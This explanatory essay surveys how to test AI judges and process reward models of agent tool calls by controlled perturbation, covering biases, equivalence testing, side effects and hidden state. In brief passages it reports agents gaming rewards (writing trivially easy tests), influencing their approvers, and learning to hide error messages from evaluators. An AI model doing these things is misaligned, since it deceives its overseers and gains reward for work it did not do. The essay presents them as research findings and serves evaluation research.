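# Testing AI judges of tool-use actions by controlled perturbation

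## What is a controlled perturbation test, and why does it work well on reasoning steps?

A controlled perturbation test checks an automated grader by changing one feature of a piece of work, holding everything else fixed, and seeing how the grade responds. The grade should stay the same if the change doesn't affect quality and fall if the change introduces an error. Researchers developed the method on written reasoning, mostly school and competition mathematics. It is harder to apply to AI agents because their work includes actions as well as text.

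An agent here is a language model that pursues a task by taking actions in software and reading the results. Suppose a shop uses one to handle complaints. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, and the agent looks up the order, reads the returns policy and sends a refund. Each action is a tool call, a structured message containing a tool's name and arguments, such as a refund request with an order number and an amount. A trajectory is the record of the whole run, which consists of the task, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls, the software's responses and the final reply.

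Most developers don't have the staff to read every trajectory, so they use another model, called a judge, to score them. Some judges are general-purpose language models given a written prompt. Others are reward models, which developers train to return a number instead of text. A process reward model is trained to score individual steps, whether or not it also scores the final result. In mathematics, a step is usually a line or a short paragraph of a solution, and the model scores each step based on the question and the solution so far.

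### Why the scores of single steps matter

Developers already use step scores to pick the best of several attempts and to train models. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that relies on these scores much more heavily. The method responds to a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to maximise the sum of its present and future rewards. Such an agent can learn a plan in which an innocent-looking early step sets up an undeserved reward later. In one experiment, the agent first wrote test cases and then code to pass them. It learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that poor code would pass.

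The remedy is myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Each action earns a single reward, r_I + r_A, and gets no credit for rewards from later steps. Here r_I is the action's immediate reward, and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

Under this scheme, the overseer's forecast is the only information about the future in the training signal. If the overseer is a judge that adds a few hundredths of a point for a confident tone, training will push the agent towards a confident tone at every step, whether or not it helps. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their agent still has an incentive to influence the source of approval, for instance by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. Developers cannot simply correct the forecast with real outcomes, because the cheating came back in a loan-screening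 exercise when the team based approval on what happened after a frozen model finished the task. So developers need to find a judge's biases another way, preferably before training starts.

Random error seems to be less of a worry. In a small simulated gridworld the team added heavy noise to the approval signal and could still get good behaviour by choosing a suitable planning horizon. A bias is different because it pushes in the same direction every time, which gives training something to exploit. (The team does not recommend the method for today's systems. They propose it for much more capable ones.)

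### The two kinds of edit

The value of a step is, loosely, how well the task should end if the solver takes that step and continues. A value-preserving edit leaves this unchanged, so any systematic change in the judge's score is bias. A value-lowering edit inserts a known fault, so a good judge's score should drop. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) writes these requirements as ΔR ≈ 0 for rewording and ΔR ≪ 0 for corrupted logic, where ΔR is the score after the edit minus the score before it.

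A tester needs both value-preserving and value-lowering tests, because a judge can pass all the value-preserving ones by giving every step 0.8, and all the value-lowering ones by marking down any change to the original wording.

Working with differences between scores also means the tester doesn't need to know what score a perfect judge would give a correct step. Software engineers have long used the same method, called metamorphic testing, on programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models that solve science problems.

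Take a solution that needs the number of pens in six boxes of seventeen. The scores below are invented.

| Step | Correct? | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 17 × 6 = 102 | Yes | 0.80 |
| To find the total we multiply 17 by 6, and working this out carefully gives us 102. | Yes | 0.88 |
| 17 × 6 = 112 | No | 0.74 |

The wordier rewrite has the same value as the original, so the judge's bias towards wordiness is 0.88 − 0.80 = 0.08. The wrong product lowers the score by 0.80 − 0.74 = 0.06, which is the judge's sensitivity to this fault. Extra words therefore change the score more than a wrong product does. If the two effects add, a wordy version of the wrong step would score 0.82, higher than the 0.80 for the short correct step.

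Now suppose a developer measures accuracy on these three steps instead, counting any score above 0.77 as a pass. The judge's accuracy is 100%, and the flaw stays hidden until someone gives the judge a long, wrong step.

One set of three scores proves little, since many judges give slightly different answers when asked the same thing twice. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) therefore send every original prompt twice. They subtract the share of verdicts that change on repetition from the share that change after the edit, and count only the difference as bias. If an edit flips 9% of verdicts and repetition flips 3%, the bias is 6 percentage points. Their judges compare two answers, and the researchers also vary which one they edit. If a judge rewards fake citations, it makes a visible mistake only when the citation is added to the worse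 answer, so a test that edits only the better answer would miss the problem.

### Why accuracy on ordinary solutions is not enough

The alternative to editing is to collect solutions as models write them and have people mark the mistakes. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did this for 3,400 solutions from twelve open models. Three to five mathematical experts looked at each solution, and the team discarded about 30% of the material, mostly because the experts could not agree. The judge has to name the earliest wrong step or say that there is none. The benchmark stops at the earliest error because a later step may be valid algebra performed on a wrong number, and it is then unclear whether to call that step correct.

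Natural errors are more realistic than errors a tester makes up, but solutions that contain them can also differ from correct ones in other ways. In the hardest part of the collection, faulty solutions averaged 8.6 steps and correct ones 7.4. A judge that marked down long solutions would catch some of the faulty ones without following the mathematics, and one that favoured long solutions would lose points for a reason nobody could identify from its accuracy alone. To separate length from correctness, a tester has to change one and keep the other fixed.

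For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) created errors instead of collecting them. They started with fully correct solutions from PRM800K, a public set of mathematics solutions with human grades for each step. They then had the language model GPT-4o rewrite the solutions to contain particular kinds of fault, such as a missing condition, a contradiction between two steps, or a confident false statement. This produced 6,216 cases in nine categories, with 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and accepted over 92% of the modifications as correct. The best model at the time scored 68.8, compared with 83.8 for people.

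Those models are long out of date, but the results for one of them, a process reward model called ReasonEval-7B, still show most clearly why raw accuracy is misleading. It classified 95.5% of the good steps correctly but only 21.2% of the faulty ones. The average case has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are faulty, so the model's overall accuracy comes to roughly 84%, about what a judge would get by approving every step. Song and colleagues avoid this problem by combining separate scores for good and faulty steps. However, one of their nine categories contains only alternative correct solutions, so a judge that approved every step would score 100 on it, as several models did.

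### What edited steps have shown about judges

Researchers have paid a good deal of attention to length. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran the pen example at scale. They lengthened reasoning steps by duplicating text or having a model rewrite them more wordily, without changing their meaning or correctness, and scored both versions with the same process reward model. The longer versions consistently scored higher.

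Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, tested five process reward models on 4,687 solutions, using three edits that don't change whether a solution is correct. They inserted redundant restatements, reordered steps that did not depend on one another, and added confidence words such as "clearly". They measured how much each edit weakened the correlation between a model's scores and correctness, and how often it inflated a score, meaning raised it by more than 10%. Restatements inflated Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's scores for 47.6% of solutions. Math-Shepherd-7B was more sensitive to order, and reordering inflated its scores for 32.8%. Confidence words inflated scores for at most 13.9%. Neutral filler, inserted as a control, barely weakened the correlation for Math-Shepherd, while reordering cut it from 0.38 to about 0.23.

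One of the five, RLHFlow-PRM-8B, looked almost immune to bias, with a figure of at most 2.8% under any edit. But its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with correctness. This is the rubber-stamp problem again, and it is why a low bias figure means little without a sensitivity figure.

Some of the length effect may come from averaging rather than from how the model processes the text. Shihab and colleagues show that if a solution's score is the average of its step scores, adding m steps to a solution of k steps changes the score by m/(k + m) times the gap between the new steps' average and the old steps' average. For example, adding five restatements that average 0.85 to ten steps that average 0.70 raises the score to 0.75. Restatements are easy to get right, so they may often score above average.

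The evidence is mixed. Tiwari and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, along with Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B, and found that style barely affected either model's scores. Rewording, padding and trimming moved the score by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. This result probably contradicts the 47.6% less than it appears to. A rise from 0.30 to 0.34 is more than 10%, so it counts as inflation by one measure, but it falls below the other measure's 0.1 threshold. Tiwari and colleagues also take the lowest step score as Qwen's score for the solution, so an extra step cannot raise that score unless it changes the scores of the steps around it.

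Both models handled faults less well. When the team attached a solution to an unrelated question, Skywork's score typically fell by about 0.8, while Qwen's mostly stayed high. When they inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, Qwen's score fell sharply in some cases and hardly changed in many others.

Results for prompted language models are just as mixed. *Judging the Judges* (2026) pairs the two kinds of edit, padding an answer in one test and truncating it in the other. Three judges preferred the padded answer, with bias scores of +0.24 to +0.44, but chose the complete answer over the truncated one in 88% to 100% of cases, so they could recognise quality and still favoured padding. A Claude model leaned slightly against padding (−0.12) and chose the complete answer 96% of the time. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), all 21 judges showed a length bias below 0.011, though its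 authors warn against extending that result beyond their single rubric and one measure of length.

Position bias, the tendency to prefer an answer because it comes first or second, seems to be fading in prompted judges. Lukassen and colleagues found that language models of 2026 hardly change their verdicts when the answers swap places. But the swap changed the verdicts of all eight typed decision models they tested, which are cheaper judges that return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone did more harm, cutting a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. A bias figure therefore applies to a particular judge, scoring rule and edit, and there is little reason to expect it to hold for others.

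### When a neutral edit is not neutral

The test depends on the value-preserving edit actually preserving value, which can be hard to determine when the edit adds redundancy. Shihab and colleagues insert redundant restatements and treat a higher score as a mistake, because the answer is no more correct than before. In PRMBench, Song and colleagues count redundant steps as faults and expect the judge to mark them down. Both choices are defensible, since a restatement doesn't change the answer but does waste the reader's time. But a judge that slightly lowers its score for redundancy would look biased in a strict invariance test and accurate on PRMBench.

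Small accidental changes can also distort a judge's verdicts. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied judges of social bias, which decide whether a passage sides with a stereotype. The team added typos, informal spelling or broken punctuation to 3,822 model-written responses about pairs of named people. None of these changes should alter a response's meaning. With typos in roughly a quarter of the words, Llama-3.1-8B changed 240 verdicts from neutral to biased and only 2 from biased to neutral. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, changed 30 from neutral to biased and 24 from biased to neutral.

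Random-looking noise thus pushed the weaker judge's verdicts almost entirely one way. In a perturbation test, if a rewriting tool makes a step longer and also slightly garbles it, the judge's reaction to the garbling will look like a reaction to length. Ryu and colleagues also concede that they did not have people check that the noisy passages kept their meaning. A misspelt name may be harder to match to a person, in which case part of the shift is a response to lost information.

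Human reviewers can catch invalid edits. Three annotators read 500 of the edited solutions in *EST-PRM* and rejected 11.3% of the reorderings, 3.6% of the restatements and 1.1% of the confidence edits. The team removed invalid cases before computing its results. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), six graduate students compared 500 pairs of answers to check whether edits to wordiness and tone had harmed the answers' accuracy or quality.

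Other teams change how they make the edits. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) use fixed substitution rules instead of letting a model rewrite freely. They also require edits to mathematics and code to keep elements such as numbers intact, though they acknowledge that useful information may still occasionally be lost. Because a model's rewrites are imperfect, *RATE* (2024) adds a second rewrite that reverses the intended change. The tester can then compare two rewritten texts. Both contain the unintended changes that the rewriter tends to make, so much of the effect of those changes cancels out.

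### What makes written steps easy to test

These problems are manageable largely because of the nature of written reasoning steps. First, the text contains everything needed to judge a step. Whether "17 × 6 = 102" is a good next line depends only on the question and the lines above it, all of which the judge can see.

Editing is also easy and has no lasting effects. A tester can change 102 to 112 in a copy of the solution, score both versions, and discard the copy. Because the original is unchanged, the tester can repeat this ten thousand times.

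Moreover, whether a reasoning step is correct depends mostly on the step itself. The product of 17 and 6 can be checked with a calculator without finishing the problem, and a tester who inserts a single fault into a correct solution knows exactly where the first error is. The steps after that error are harder to label, as *ProcessBench* recognises.

Finally, a solver can undo a wrong step. Someone who notices the 112 two lines later can cross it out and carry on from 102, and nothing outside the page has changed. But when an agent sends a refund to the wrong customer, the money is gone until somebody recovers it.

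## What does it mean for two actions to have the same true value?

A step's value is, loosely, how well the task should end from there. That definition is precise enough for a line of arithmetic but too vague for an action. For example, an agent handling the broken lamp could look up the order by its number or by the customer's surname. A tester who wants to swap one lookup for the other needs to know what would make their values equal.

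Reinforcement learning has an exact definition, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, apply to agents that fix software:

Q^π(s, a) = E[R | take action a in state s, then follow π]

- s is the state, meaning everything that can affect what happens next. For a software agent this includes the files, the task, the conversation so far and the output of earlier tool calls.
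- a is the action, a single tool call with its arguments.
- π is the continuation policy, the rule or model that chooses every later action.
- R is the return, the score of the finished run. Li and colleagues give 1 if the final code passes a set of held-out tests and 0 if it fails.
- E is the average over all the ways the run could go, since models choose their actions partly at random.

When R is either 0 or 1, Q^π(s, a) is the probability of success. Two actions a and b have the same value in state s if Q^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, b). A value-preserving edit replaces an action with another of the same value.

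*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses the same quantity for mathematics, where the state is just the question and the lines written so far. Much of an agent's state is in the software it uses.

### What the value depends on

The same tool call can be right in one state and wrong in another. A £40 refund is a good action if nobody has refunded the order yet, and a bad one if a colleague refunded it an hour ago. A tester should therefore compare two actions from the same state. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, one step lowers the chance of success by 5 percentage points from a promising position and another raises it by 20 points from a poor one, but ranking by Q^π still favours the harmful step. They prefer to score progress, which is Q^π minus the value of the state before the step. Either score gives the same comparison between two actions from the same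 state, because the value subtracted is the same for both.

The continuation policy matters just as much. Suppose the order number brings up the right order, while the surname brings up two orders, one of which belongs to a stranger. A careful agent compares the addresses and always picks the right one. A hasty agent takes the first result, which is right half the time. From the right order, the careful agent finishes the task 95% of the time and the hasty one 90%. A third agent never manages to issue a refund at all. (These numbers are invented.)

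| Continuation policy | Value of searching by number | Value of searching by surname | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Hasty agent | 0.90 | 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Agent that cannot issue refunds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two searches have the same value under the best policy and under the worst one, but their values differ greatly under policies of intermediate quality. Setlur and colleagues describe the same pattern in mathematics, where a very capable solver reaches the answer after either a good or a bad step, and a very weak one fails after either.

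So a claim that two actions have equal value has to name a policy. The obvious choice is the agent the judge will score, though the claim may stop being true once training changes that agent. A claim that an edit lowers an action's value has to name a policy too. If a tester replaces the number search with the surname search as a deliberate fault, and the careful agent takes over from there, the edit hasn't lowered the value, so a judge is correct to keep its score the same.

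Finally, the value depends on what the return counts. The surname search shows the agent a stranger's order. If the return counts only whether the right customer got the money, the two searches still have equal value for the careful agent. If it also penalises looking at records the task didn't require, the surname search has a lower value. Benchmarks differ in what they count. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) scores changes to the database separately from the number of calls and their cost. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, adds checks for requirements that can't be verified from the database alone. Researchers who disagree about whether a redundant reasoning step is a fault are in effect disagreeing about what the return should count. If the return deducts 0.01 per call, one unnecessary search lowers a value of 0.95 to 0.94.

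### Three grades of equivalence

A tester can't determine Q^π from a tool call alone, so they have to establish equality indirectly. They can aim for one of three grades of equivalence, listed here from strictest to loosest.

| Grade | Evidence needed | Edits that can qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Identical resulting state | Run both actions from the same starting state and compare everything they leave behind | Listing the same named arguments in a different order; calling the same function by another name |
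| Identical state once irrelevant fields are removed | The same comparison, plus a reason to think that nothing later depends on the ignored fields | Swapping two independent updates; using a different tool that makes the same change |
| Equal expected return by different routes | Many continuations of each action under a named policy | Finding an order by number or by surname |

The most useful result is that two actions lead to an identical state, because we can then show that their values are equal without naming a policy. If the return comes at the end of the run, then Q^π(s, a) = E[V^π(s′)], where s′ is the state after the action and V^π(s′) is the expected return from there under π. Two actions that lead to the same s′ therefore have the same value for the careful agent, the hasty agent and any other. This also holds for any return that depends only on what s′ records and what happens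 afterwards.

The conversation is part of the state, so two calls that are worded differently leave different text for the agent to read before it chooses its next action. In practice, "identical state" therefore means an identical environment. The tester either assumes that the agent will ignore the difference in wording or shows it the same version in both continuations.

Even the environment can be hard to compare. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps. They counted how many replays matched the originals:

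| What had to match | Matches out of 71, original settings | Matches out of 71, random-number generator reset before each interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and final verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and final verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Final verdict only | 70 | 70 |

For one of the runs, they then took two reconstructions that matched on all three counts and had identical database rows. They made the same request for a password-reset code in each. The responses matched but the new rows didn't, because the random-number generators had reached different points. That difference is probably harmless, since either code would work. But in another test on the same pair, the program logged out and then tried to edit a playlist using an earlier login token. One reconstruction accepted the edit and the other refused it, so matching rows are strong evidence that two states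 are the same, but not proof.

Removing irrelevant fields is often unavoidable, because two runs rarely produce the same timestamps. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) compares the database before and after a run and ignores a declared list of fields, such as the time of the last update. Any other change that the task doesn't call for counts as a side effect and fails the run. *AgentSkiller* (2026) compares the changes made by two runs instead of their final states, so a randomly generated identifier doesn't count as a difference. It is more permissive than *Agent-Diff* and accepts additional operations if they are valid, so two runs can both pass and leave different states.

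Ignoring a field assumes that it won't affect the rest of the run. For example, if the shop calculates its 30-day returns window from the time of the last update, that timestamp affects which refunds are allowed. Comparing only the start and end states can also hide events. Two writes that restore the original value leave no net difference, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Approved Actions*. If an agent cancels an order and then reinstates it, the database may end up unchanged even though the customer has received two confusing emails.

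*AgentLens* (2026) uses a method for coding agents that needs less computation: rules that match actions by their recorded content. The rules must handle agents that use different search programs, such as grep and rg, or read overlapping parts of a file. They assign full confidence only to exact matches. The method is sensible for proposing candidate pairs, but a tester would still want to run the actions.

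### Judging equivalence by the end state

The loosest grade allows the two actions to lead to different states, so long as the run goes equally well on average. The nearest published example is a benchmark by Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, which tests agents on scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta adapts metamorphic testing by defining a pair (φ, ψ), in which φ changes the task description and ψ specifies how the final states should be related. In most cases the requirement is

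v(S_f, S_0) = v(S′_f, S_0)

where v is the verifier, a program that checks whether the agent did the task. S_0 is the starting state, S_f is the final state under the original description, and S′_f is the final state under the changed one. The agent can take a different route each time as long as the verdict is the same.

Two actions can have the same true value even if they lead to different final states, as long as both states get the same verdict. In one task, the agent has to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for Bob, and the verifier checks that the booking on that flight is confirmed and in Bob's name. An agent that also booked Bob on the more expensive flight would satisfy both conditions, so it would get the same verdict as an agent that booked only the cheapest one.

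Gupta also changes the request rather than the action, since the aim is to test agents, not judges. To adapt the idea to actions, a tester would have to account for how little can be learned about expected return from one verdict per action. The hasty agent succeeds after 45% of its surname searches. If a tester sees one of those successes, the surname search will look equivalent to the number search, which succeeds twice as often. *One Success Isn't Reliability* likewise accepts any order of lookups, and recovery from failed calls, if the final requirements are met. That is a fair way to grade a finished run, but it doesn't measure the value of a step within it.

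An edit can also preserve the meaning of a text but change the value of the state for the agent that reads it. In Gupta's results, agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from 2024, succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original requests, but in 88.1% with paraphrases, distracting details and mid-task corrections. Gupta reasonably treats the drop as brittleness in the agents. In terms of Q^π, though, the altered request put those agents in a state worth almost 9 points less, even though they were supposed to do the same thing. A judge that gave lower scores after the altered request might therefore have been forecasting correctly.

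### What it costs to show equality by sampling

When two actions lead to different states, the tester has to estimate both values. To do this, the tester saves the environment, takes each action from that saved point, lets the agent run to the end many times after each one, and compares the success rates.

An ordinary significance test can't establish that two actions are equal just by finding no difference. It measures how strongly the data contradict the assumption that the actions are equal, and with few runs they rarely contradict it strongly enough to matter. Suppose each action succeeds in 10 runs out of 20. The observed difference is zero, but the 90% confidence interval runs from about −26 to +26 percentage points, so one action could be far better than the other. A tester who took the lack of a significant difference as proof of equality could reach that conclusion about any two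 actions by doing few enough runs. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that an ordinary p-value can only provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester chooses a margin δ, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and must rule out a difference of δ or more in either direction. At the usual 5% error rate, the whole 90% confidence interval must lie between −δ and +δ.

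The number of runs follows in four steps. Let p be the success rate and n the number of runs per action.

1. The standard error of the difference between the two observed success rates is SE = √(2p(1 − p)/n).
2. The 90% interval extends 1.645 SE on each side of the observed difference. It fits inside the margin only if the observed difference is within δ − 1.645 SE of zero.
3. If the actions really are equal, the observed difference will fall within 1.282 SE of zero 80% of the time. For the test to succeed 80% of the time (its power), δ − 1.645 SE must equal 1.282 SE.
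4. Solving for n gives n = (1.645 + 1.282)² · 2p(1 − p)/δ².

With a success rate of 50% and a margin of 5 points, n = 8.567 × 0.5/0.0025, or about 1,700 runs per action. Doubling the margin divides this number by four.

| Success rate | Runs per action, 10-point margin | Runs per action, 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 429 | 1,714 |
| 85% | 219 | 874 |
| 95% | 82 | 326 |

A worked example for clinical trials from UC Davis Health also gives 219 per group for an 85% success rate and a 10-point margin. Some published formulas give smaller numbers. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses 0.842 in place of 1.282, which would reduce the 1,714 runs to about 1,240. But 0.842 allows for error in only one direction, and when the true difference is zero the estimate can miss in either direction, so the test's power would be 60% rather than 80%.

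All these figures also assume that the actions are exactly equal. If the true difference is 2 points, only 3 points of a 5-point margin remain, and the number of runs needed per action rises to about 3,400.

Whether this is affordable depends on the task. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) puts the price of a complex run with a frontier model at $5 to $15. At that price, 1,714 runs of each action would cost roughly $17,000 to $51,000 per pair. Bhardwaj's own experiments were much simpler and cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or about 3 cents each, which works out to around $100 per pair and $20,000 for 200 pairs. Continuations that start halfway through a task should be somewhat cheaper than full runs.

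Pairing the runs can help. If the tester can match each continuation of one action with a continuation of the other, the term 2p(1 − p) is replaced by the share of matched runs that end differently. Singh compared compressed language models with their originals on the same questions and found that pairing typically cut the requirement by a factor of about four. Agents will probably benefit less, because two runs that begin with different tool results soon diverge.

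Another option is to certify a type of edit instead of each pair, by spreading the runs over many tasks. This shows that the edit makes little difference on average, which may be enough for estimating a judge's average bias. It doesn't show that the two actions in any particular pair have equal value, because gains and losses can cancel. In one of Singh's comparisons, two compressed versions of a model scored within 0.6 points on 1,000 mathematics problems, yet 9.1% of the answers went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right.

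The margin also limits how small a bias the test can detect. Suppose a judge predicts the probability of success and scores one action 4 percentage points higher than another. If the tester has shown only that the true values are within 5 points of each other, the judge may be biased or may have noticed a real 4-point difference. To detect a 2-point bias, the tester would need a margin of at most 2 points, which takes about 10,700 runs per action at a 50% success rate.

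Confirming that an edit lowers an action's value takes far fewer runs when the fault is serious. The hasty agent's success rate falls from 90% to 45% when it searches by surname, and about a dozen runs of each action would usually be enough to detect a drop that large.

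## Why do side effects, hidden state and delayed consequences make value hard to hold fixed?

A tester can pad a written solution by repeating a sentence and barely change its value, but repeating an action is riskier. In the broken-lamp case, the agent wastes a moment if it looks up the order twice, but the shop may pay twice if the agent sends the refund twice. Both edits add one duplicate call to the record, so the text alone doesn't show which edit is neutral.

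An action's value is hard to hold fixed because the action changes the environment. Its value can also depend on records that the judge doesn't see, and its consequences may arrive many steps later.

### Side effects

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice leaves the environment in the same state as doing it once. Setting a customer's balance to £40 is idempotent, but adding £40 to it is not.

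A tester can't tell from a tool's name whether repeating a call will do further harm. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) built a sandbox of six simulated services. Refunds there are naturally idempotent, so repeating one does no further harm, but an email or a software deployment happens again with every call. Whether a repeated charge does harm depends on its idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise the repeat. If the agent sends a charge twice with the same key, the customer pays once, but if it changes the key, the customer pays twice, although the records of the two cases differ by only a few characters.

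These rules greatly affected the agents' results. Li made write requests return errors even though the writes had taken effect or were about to. The strongest models then duplicated 1.5% of the writes that accepted an idempotency key, but 28% of the non-idempotent writes, even where the agent could check an up-to-date list.

Whether an agent can undo an action is a separate matter, as these examples show:

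| Action | Does a second call change anything more? | Can the agent undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Set a ticket's status to "closed" | No | Yes |
| Delete a file that has no backup | No | No |
| Add a comment to a ticket | Yes | Usually, by deleting the comment |
| Send an email | Yes | No |

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agent steps with human labels, points out that backtracking can often repair a mathematical error but can't recall a mistaken email or restore an essential file. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for an answer. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point wouldn't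 undo the renaming either.

An action's effect can also change while its text stays the same. Coding agents sometimes specify an edit by line number, such as "replace lines 40–52". If the file has gained a line near the top since the agent read it, the edit overwrites the wrong lines and the tool still reports success. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measured this problem with 640 edits to 224 Python files. The study fixed the correct final version of each file in advance, altered the starting file, applied the edit and compared the result with the correct version. When lines shifted by one, line-number edits silently corrupted 99.1% of files.

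Search-and-replace edits, which quote the code they should change, were much safer. When the quoted code had to match exactly and in only one place, the edits either worked or failed with an error the agent could read. When Althoubi allowed several matches and used the first, about 2% of the edits changed the wrong code.

Althoubi created the shifts deliberately, so 99.1% isn't an estimate of how often real agents corrupt files. But the result shows how easily a matched pair of actions can stop matching. The line-number edit and the search-and-replace edit produce the same final file, and therefore have the same value, when the file is unchanged, but not after one extra blank line is added. A tester could cause this by accident. If the tester adds a seemingly harmless comment to a file at step 3 and the agent edits that file by line number at step 9, the comment can ruin the edit.

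### Hidden state

A refund request reads the same whether or not a colleague has already refunded the order. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a support desk where this is true. Its refund tool pays even if the agent never checked whether the order was eligible, as a real payment service would. Some of the simulated orders have expired return windows, and some have earlier refunds.

To test a judge fairly in such cases, we need to separate the action's true value from the best estimate available to the judge. The judge's view is the part of the trajectory or environment that the tester shows it. The best estimate from that view is

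E[Q | view] = Σ_s P(s | view) · Q^π(s, a)

An action's expected value is the sum of its values in every state consistent with the view, each multiplied by that state's probability.

Suppose 1,000 runs look identical to the judge when the agent sends the refund. In 950 of them nobody has refunded the order, and the action's value is 1. In the other 50 a colleague already has, and its value is 0. The best estimate is 0.95 for every run. (These numbers are invented.)

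| Hidden fact | Runs | True value | Judge's score | Error per run | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier refund | 950 | 1 | 0.95 | −0.05 | −47.5 |
| Earlier refund | 50 | 0 | 0.95 | +0.95 | +47.5 |

The judge misses all 50 bad refunds, but it has no bias because its errors cancel out. No other scoring rule using the same information would have a smaller mean squared error. A judge that gave every run 0.99 would have a bias of 0.04, which a developer could correct by adjusting the scores. But the developer would have to show the judge the refund history for it to catch the 50 bad refunds.

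The same separation works for any score:

score − Q = (score − E[Q | view]) + (E[Q | view] − Q)

The first bracket is the judge's own error, and the second is the error from missing information. For a written arithmetic step, the second is essentially zero because nothing is hidden.

A perturbation test can make a judge look insensitive to a fault it had no way to see. Suppose a tester takes clean runs and adds an earlier refund to the database without changing anything the judge reads. The true value falls from 1 to 0, but the judge's score stays at 0.95. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), which plants faults in the runs of clinical agents, gives a general rule based on paired discrimination. This is the share of faulty runs a judge flags minus the share it flags of their clean parents, the correct runs the faulty ones were made from. If the fault doesn't change what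 the judge reads, the expected paired discrimination is zero for any judge that relies only on its input. A judge that flags 30% of the clean parents will flag about 30% of the faulty runs too, however good its prompt or training.

Hidden state also complicates value-preserving edits. Suppose the tester takes one of the 950 good runs and adds a step where the agent reads the refund history and finds it empty. The refund is worth 1 both before and after the edit, but the best estimate of its value rises from 0.95 to 1, so a judge that raises its score is responding correctly to new evidence. A fair invariance test therefore has to keep both Q and E[Q | view] fixed.

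Even an edit to tone can change the judge's evidence about an action's value. Adding "clearly" to a mathematical step gives the judge no information that it couldn't work out from the step itself, but "I have confirmed that the order is eligible" in an agent's run may be informative if agents that write it have usually done the check.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gives a worked example in which an agent sees the same response under several hidden states. An agent asks a tool to create something, such as a software release, and the call times out. The agent then searches for the release and gets "not_found". The original call may have failed, it may still be running, or it may have finished without yet appearing in the search. In the table, an action scores 1 if the run ends with exactly one release and the agent has marked the task complete.

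| Next action | Original call failed | Original call still running | Original call finished, search out of date | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a different key | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Mark the task complete | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

A judge that scores the unprotected retry at 1/3 is right on average, even though it is wrong in each of the three cases. A tester who saw only a run where the retry happened to work might label the retry a good action. The benchmark avoids this by scoring the outcome of the retry separately from whether the visible evidence justified it.

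The averages depend on the benchmark weighting the three cases equally. If the original call had failed in 90% of real cases, the unprotected retry would be worth 0.9. A tester therefore needs to know how common each hidden state is where the agent works before calling a judge's score biased.

Giving the judge access to the database would often help, but Li's proof about agents shows that it isn't always enough. Suppose a payment request times out and the service doesn't accept keys. The request may never go through, or it may go through after a long delay. An agent that always completes the task in the first case must eventually resend the request. Until the delayed payment appears, every check gives the same result in both cases, so the agent will also resend in the second case, and the customer will pay twice. A judge that queries the same database during the delay can't tell the cases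 apart either. In Li's experiments, the strongest models created duplicates in 0.5% of episodes when a timed-out request had already taken effect, but in 56% when it was still in progress.

#### When missing information becomes bias

The claim that a judge isn't biased when it misses an invisible fault needs qualifying if developers train models on its scores. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's preferences between its outputs. The paper models an evaluator who sees only part of a run, whereas earlier theory assumed that evaluators see everything that happened. This evaluator rates the run by its expected return, given what they believe about the part they can't see.

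In one example, an agent installs software and can stop error messages from reaching the log. If the log doesn't mention a particular package, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failed installation. An evaluator who thinks hiding is unlikely will give a hidden failure a better score than a visible one, and training on those scores then teaches the agent to hide errors.

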